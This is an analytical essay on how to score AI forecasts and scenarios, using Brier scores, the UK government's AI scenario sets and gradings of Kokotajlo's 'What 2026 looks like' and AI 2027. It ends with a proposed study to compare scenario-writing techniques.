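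Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, recommend using AGI forecasts the way defence planners use contingencies. Planners pick contingencies that are plausible, consequential and demanding, and prepare for them without first agreeing on the probability of war. This is sensible, but "plausible" is a rough judgement of probability, so accuracy still matters.

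### How to score a scenario

A scorer first extracts claims that have a date and that events could prove wrong. "AI does most office work in 2045" would need a definition of office work and a source of data. Before anyone knows the outcome, the scenario's author gives each claim a probability. Afterwards the scorer compares the probabilities with events, often using the Brier score:

(p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens, while someone who gives it 0.2 scores 0.64. Answering 0.5 to everything always scores 0.25.

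Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence should expect a worse Brier score, on which lower is better. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects to score 0.21 by reporting 0.7, but 0.25 by reporting 0.9.

A recent AI forecast may have done very badly, but this is hard to establish. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress at the AI company Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate, based on figures from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. If the estimate is right, that forecast scores at least 0.92, close to the worst possible score. But METR's range for the total speed-up, from all causes, was 1.3 to 3 times. If there is, say, a 70% chance that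 the speed-up was that large, the expected score is about 0.65.

Scenarios without probabilities can't have a Brier score. A scorer can check only their coverage, meaning whether events resembled at least one scenario in the set. Adding scenarios or loosening the definition of a match raises coverage without improving the existing scenarios. In the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), for example, officials scored each of five scenarios from 1 to 5 on capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation, which allows 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. If a match requires events to come within one point of a scenario on all five scales, the set covers 430 combinations, or 14%. If the judge allows two points, the same set covers 2,133, or 68%.

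### The UK government's scenarios, before and after

Officials developed that set in 2023, in time for the UK's AI Safety Summit. They combined expert workshops with morphological analysis, which the Centre for Future Generations later used for its own scenarios, also without assigning probabilities. Choosing one of two extremes on each of five scales gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 by removing incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

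The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June 2026, replaced all five using the same method:

| Developed in 2023 (capability score) | June 2026 (what AI can do by 2030) |
|---|---|
| AI Disappoints (1) | Slow Burn (beats humans at a minority of cognitive tasks) |
| AI "Wild West" (3) | Open Frontier (the same) |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce (4) | Augmented Growth (matches most humans at most cognitive tasks) |
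| Unpredictable Advanced AI (5) | Transformation Economy (the same) |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge (5) | Take-Off (beats experts at virtually all cognitive tasks) |

The scenario with the least progress now assumes more advanced AI than before, although the rows don't pair each old scenario with its replacement. In "AI Disappoints", AI improves only somewhat after the early 2020s and investors look for the next big thing. In "Slow Burn", progress slows from the much higher level of 2026. The office cites an increase in the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time, from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It also cites a surge in investment, the rise of Chinese models and a change in American policy.

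Other changes were unrelated to events. After comments from reviewers, the team separated job losses from AI adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it. The 2023 team had deliberately left out mostly favourable futures, but the new set includes an economic boom with many new roles.

By late 2026, "AI Disappoints" is clearly a poor description of what has happened since 2023. The set as a whole is much harder to judge. The office expects the real future to contain elements of every scenario, so almost no outcome could count against the set. The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies. A mismatch in 2030 might therefore mean only that a policy had worked, which makes the scenarios nearly useless as evidence about accuracy.

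### "What 2026 looks like"

Kokotajlo, who compiled the list of possible changes before AGI, took much more of a risk in *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote it for an event he announced in *Vignettes workshop* (2021), where participants would write future histories and criticise the implausible parts of one another's work. He started with a history of 2022, took it as given when he wrote the history of 2023, and continued this way to 2026. This is almost the opposite of backcasting. Kokotajlo complained that authors usually choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future.

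A reader on the forum LessWrong later graded the first three years in *Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025), finding 35 claims:

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

This is an impressive record for a story written more than a year before ChatGPT, but the share of claims that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the verdicts and relied mostly on intuition. Some of the claims, such as "the hype is building", are vague. The grader had the impression that Kokotajlo did better on technology than on its effects on society.

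Kokotajlo gave no probabilities, so his Brier score depends on how confident he was. If he had given 70% to each of the 26 claims that turned out clearly right or wrong, he would have scored 0.20. At 90% he would have scored 0.23, not much better than giving every claim 50%. He warned readers that he expected events to diverge quickly from the story, so 70% is probably closer to his view.

His claims about 2025 and 2026 also had mixed results. Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through many of them with him:

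- He expected developers in 2025 to care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work longer before answering. This was largely right.
- He expected AI assistants to do serious economic work in 2026 without speeding up world economic growth. Both parts look right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July, but finds no large effects on GDP or employment.
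- He expected these assistants to grow out of AI trained on games, especially the board game Diplomacy. Developers instead trained them on mathematics, coding and web research.
- He expected AI propaganda and censorship to help split the internet into rival territories, including a "Christian Coalition" network built by Mormons. This didn't happen, though Kokotajlo thinks hidden propaganda may be more common than it appears.

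The Mormon network is one of the story's strangest ideas and one of its clearest failures, while many of its correct predictions extend technical trends. This is only one scenario, but it is consistent with the earlier arithmetic on ridiculous ideas, which gave little reason to expect strange details to come true more often.

### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a research group, and published a sequel with Lifland and three others. *AI 2027* (2025) describes AI systems that take over AI research and become superhuman during 2027. Unlike the UK officials, Kokotajlo and his colleagues state that their goal is "predictive accuracy". They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

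The scenario has a second, more hopeful ending. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to *AI 2027* that this ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. That makes it closer to a backcast than the first. Events haven't yet tested either ending.

The authors' own grades for the scenario's pace changed a great deal within a year:

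| Date of grading | Result |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace |
| August 2026 | Progress ran at about 70–90% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | The speed-up of AI progress by AI was about five months ahead |

The earliest grade, 65%, comes from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and averages very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. But OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on the weighting. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and counting all 15 equally raises the grade to 75%.

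After writing the scenario, the authors lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers at the time. One of them explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that one low grade mostly reflected this revision, rather than slower improvement in 2025.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives the August figure. Todd counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts of the period. But a grade for pace can hide errors, because being too slow on one measure offsets being too fast on another. The scenario's forecast for September 2026 was that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. That is a large error, even though it makes the scenario look less like hype.

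The November result concerns a single measure and depends on the uncertain estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up, but it still changed the forecasters' expectations. Their forecasts for advanced AI had moved later during 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that they were moving earlier again by April 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless it was deliberately slowed down. A reader could reasonably have judged *AI 2027* too fast in December 2025 and about right a year later, but neither judgment would be much evidence about whether the scenario's ending was accurate.

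### Why one success proves little about a technique

Kokotajlo wrote both of his scenarios as histories, one period at a time, but it is hard to tell how much this technique contributed to their accuracy because he also had other advantages. He told Collier that he had reasoned from existing technology to the obvious next step, and had extrapolated trends in the size of models from work by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Sarma and colleagues also think that trends in computing power have real predictive value. The same forecasts might have been just as accurate if he had written them as a list. A second success by the same author, using much the same technique, can't show whether the author or the technique was responsible.

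Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, recalls in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo admits to some luck with the exact years. People also remember a scenario because it came true. If 40 people had written AI scenarios in 2021, each with a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 87% (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). To judge how surprising Kokotajlo's result is, one would need to read the other scenarios from the workshop too.

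When AI progresses faster than most people expect, anyone who habitually expects rapid change will look skilful, whatever technique they use. Todd finds that over the 18 months to October 2026 almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would progress, especially superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

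Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for the year, which allows a rough comparison with people who wrote no scenario. According to the AI Futures Project, the respondents also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting 88% by the end of the year against an actual 81%. They underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, whereas *AI 2027* came close for OpenAI. This slightly favours the scenario, but the survey involved different people and different questions.

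There is better evidence that writing the story affected its content. Kokotajlo reports that he thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about themselves only when he reached that part of the story. He also filtered for plausibility by repeatedly asking what would really happen, so his example is not evidence for techniques that deliberately suspend plausibility. No grading described here tests causal layered analysis, the four generic futures, premortems or futures wheels.

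### The state of AGI forecasting

Sarma and colleagues, in a review drafted mostly by language models and checked by people, find that AGI forecasting still lacks much of what a fair test would require. It has no resolved forecasts for checking calibration, too few outsiders test the most influential models, and benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Many shorter-term forecasts have since resolved, as Todd's comparison shows, but none was about the world after AGI.

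Differences in how AI milestones are defined also make forecasts harder to compare and score. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines to outperform humans at every task is 2047, but the date for the full automation of labour is 2116. Rewording a single definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The baseline image would be difficult to score even in 2045, because two judges could easily disagree about whether AI did "most office work".

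The review recommends that independent institutions compare predictions with outcomes. For now, *AI 2027* does much of its own grading. It is unusually open about its errors, but it also chooses the measures and the weights.

### A study that could answer the question

Researchers could extend the experiment on rewriting the baseline image so that it tests accuracy as well as content:

1. Every participant reads the same briefing, since a briefing can steer a group, and gives probabilities for the same 40 questions. These resolve within three years. Half concern AI's abilities, and half concern employers, courts, taxes and other institutions.
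2. The researchers randomly assign groups to causal layered analysis, a futures wheel, year-by-year scenario writing or free discussion, with equal time for each.
3. Each group writes one scenario set three years ahead and another set in 2045.
4. Judges who don't know which technique a group used rate the scenarios for novelty, coherence and assumptions carried over from the present.
5. Somebody outside the groups turns claims from the nearer scenarios into precise questions and mixes them together. All participants give probabilities for this pool and answer the original 40 questions again.
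6. An independent panel decides what happened, and the researchers calculate the Brier scores.

Without the common pool, a group could look accurate by filling its scenario with safe claims. Repeating the 40 questions shows whether each person improved. Language models could help extract the claims. The LessWrong grader tried this with OpenAI's o3-mini, which found 23 valid claims but gave verdicts that differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. Current models would probably do much better, though people should still check the verdicts.

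A better average score wouldn't be enough to show that a technique worked. Suppose 20 questions ask whether AI will pass some threshold. Groups in free discussion answer 50% to all of them, while a technique leads other groups to answer 70% to all of them:

| Thresholds that AI passes | Score after free discussion | Score after the technique |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

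The technique has only made people expect more change, which makes their forecasts more accurate if AI progresses quickly and less accurate if it doesn't. A technique that improves judgement should raise the probabilities people assign to events that happen more than those they assign to events that don't. Recruiting more groups wouldn't remove the luck, because every group's forecasts would be judged against the same three years. Doing so would require repeating the study in other years and on other subjects.

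Researchers could also use the judges' ratings to test whether groups with more novel scenarios made better forecasts. If they did, this would finally connect the techniques' effect on content with their effect on accuracy. If their forecasts were worse, users would have to choose between novelty and accuracy.

### Why short-term scores may not carry over

Assuming that institutions will stay the same usually gives a very good forecast over three years. Todd wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while", and so far it has. Suppose one of the 40 questions asks whether most office workers will still have an employer in three years. A group in free discussion might answer 98%, and a group that spent two hours imagining a world without firms might answer 90%. If most workers do still have an employer, the first answer scores 0.0004 and the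 second 0.01, where lower is better. The technique made this forecast worse, but loosening the same assumptions might make a forecast for 2045 much better. Researchers who chose techniques by their three-year scores could end up choosing the ones that keep people's assumptions closest to the present.

Technical trends may also become less reliable. *AI 2027* bases its forecast up to the end of 2026 largely on extending straight trend lines, but from 2027 it expects AI's effect on AI research to start bending them. Kokotajlo adds that his 2021 scenario had to anticipate the steps from text predictors to agents, whereas *AI 2027* covers many more transitions, including explosive growth in AI's abilities. Someone good at extending trends might have no special talent for describing courts or families after those transitions.

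Published scenarios can also change what happens. *AI 2027* expresses the hope that events will prove it wrong. If governments read the scenario and slow AI down in response, it will have been useful even though it scores badly for accuracy.

Conditional questions would deal with part of this problem. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI automates more than half of AI research. The study could ask each group what would happen to employment, tax revenue and company law in the two years after AI passes that threshold, and score the answers only if it does. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the wait might be short. The answers would still cover only the first two years after the threshold, when most laws and contracts would date from before it.
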